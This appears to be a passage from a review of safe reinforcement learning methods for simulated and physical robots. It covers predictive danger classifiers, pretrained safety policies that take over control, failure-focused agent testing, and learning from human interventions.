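Blocking an unsafe action at the last moment does not help a vehicle that cannot stop in time. Xu and colleagues studied this with a simulated puck that has to avoid a barrier. One version can stop in a single step, but the other needs 13 because it has a top speed of 0.025 and can change its speed by at most 0.002 per step.

To collect examples, a human labelled the obstacle itself as unsafe, which took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the four-legged robot. Xu and colleagues sped up the collection by starting some episodes near the obstacle and hiding the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. With a physical robot, someone would have to step in before these collisions to prevent damage.

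The method trains four classifiers on the labels, along with a model that predicts what happens after each action. Before the agent acts, the model simulates the next several steps, and the classifiers check the predicted states. If any state looks too dangerous, a planner chooses a different action. The classifiers can therefore detect danger while the puck still has room to stop, even if the labels mark only the obstacle.

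Xu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. The agent had almost no catastrophes with either puck, and fewer than with last-moment blocking in the tasks where it had to react early. In most of these tasks, last-moment blocking still led to far fewer catastrophes than the underlying learning algorithm alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this reduction to storing safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers. But the agent also had a blocker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the buffers.

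Blocking can also prevent the agent from learning what is dangerous. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for approaching danger, the agent learned about the barrier only because the classifiers sometimes missed a collision. Its results varied more, and it did not find the best policy.

The warning also depends on an accurate model of how the puck moves. If the puck's brakes became half as strong, it would need 25 steps to stop instead of 13. The labels for the barrier would still be correct, but a model based on the old brakes would trigger the warning too late.

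### A safety policy learned in advance

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first train a policy only to keep the agent safe. This policy can then take control while a second policy learns to reach goals. They tested this on a simulated drone and on a version of Cart-Pole in which the cart has to move to a given position. Leaving the permitted range of positions or angles counts as a mistake and ends the episode.

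The safety policy practises in simulation for 2 million steps on Cart-Pole and 2.5 million with the drone, starting from a wide range of states. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in a region of safe, stable states and 0 elsewhere. If it takes $n$ steps to return to this region and then stays there, its return is $G = \gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

$$n = \frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)G\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

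With $\gamma = 0.99$, a predicted return of 50 means the policy needs about 69 steps to recover. The critics predict a range of possible returns, and the agent averages the slowest 10% of recovery times. In the main Cart-Pole setting, the safety policy takes control when this average exceeds 70 steps, and the goal policy can resume when the average drops below 30.

An estimate of recovery time can be misleading on its own. The true recovery time jumps from a finite number to infinity at the point of no return, but a neural network's output changes smoothly, so the network may predict recovery from a state where recovery is impossible. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore add critics that estimate how close the agent will come to the edge of the permitted range.

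While learning the goal policy, the agent made at most 27 mistakes in any Cart-Pole run and at most 7 in any drone run, and some runs had none. These counts exclude mistakes made while training the safety policy. An ordinary method without a safety policy made far more mistakes, but it reached 98% of the Cart-Pole goals, compared with 70% for the agent with a safety policy. Some goals lie near the edge of the permitted range, and the safety policy keeps the cart away from the edge. When control switched in both directions at 30 steps, the agent made no mistakes in any run, but the cart reached few goals.

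The result depended heavily on how the safety policy was trained. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for Cart-Pole and used each in three runs. One policy allowed no mistakes in any run, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a run. In the main Cart-Pole setting, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, which means it had taken over too late. In a typical failed episode, the critics disagreed strongly before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had not practised enough in those states.

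The method relies on the same laws of movement applying throughout the environment, so that an agent that learns to balance in one place can balance in another. It also keeps the safety policy and its critics fixed while the goal policy learns, so they cannot learn from new mistakes. If the drone later had to carry a load that made it tip over, the safety policy could let it tip over repeatedly. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

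### Failures of weaker agents

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that ordinary tests do not reveal how it fails. If it fails in one episode out of 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random tests will find no failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) presents a method that uses the failures of related but less robust agents to learn which situations are likely to cause failure, then tests the better agent mainly in those situations.

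Suppose that all the failures happen in 1% of situations, in which the agent fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the testers could identify these situations, 10,000 tests there would produce about 10 failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in random tests. They would then correct for having chosen difficult cases, and estimate the overall failure rate as

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

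In simulations of driving and a humanoid robot, the method found failures and estimated their frequency in minutes to hours instead of days. It can also reuse data from the agent's training. The method evaluates agents and does not prevent accidents during training, but developers could add the failures it finds to an agent's memory before deployment.

Using old failures to choose test situations is less risky than using them as danger labels. If the better agent can now handle a situation in which a weaker one crashed, the testers waste some tests, but the agent does not become too cautious. Failures that weaker agents never had, perhaps because those agents never got far enough, are a more serious problem. Testers can keep the estimate correct on average by giving every situation some chance of selection, but if a new kind of failure has only a tiny chance, most rounds of testing will still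 miss it.

### From simulation to physical robots

Simulation is an obvious source of failures to learn from, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a safety critic must encounter unsafe actions during pretraining to prevent them later. Saunders and colleagues caution that using simulated experience in the real world requires better simulation and better transfer methods. They also argue that in many tasks nobody can accurately simulate how people will react, although safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

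Experiments that train and test in the same simulator do not measure this difference. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues ran both phases in simulation, so their low mistake counts show that a safety policy can help with a new task, but not that it works on a real drone. Miao's robot climbed real stairs after training in simulation, but this does not show whether the failures in its memory resembled those the physical robot would have had.

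Some researchers instead train robots in the real world, with a person ready to take over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two earlier ways of learning from such interventions. HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections in both the replay buffer and a separate demonstration buffer, and RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. Both let the robot learn from situations where a human stepped in, even if no accident followed.

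*UniIntervene++* proposes a second agent that decides when to intervene, which corrective action to take and when to return control. The agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so unlike a fixed safety policy, it can adapt to conditions that nobody simulated. Until it adapts, the robot still depends on a human to prevent accidents.
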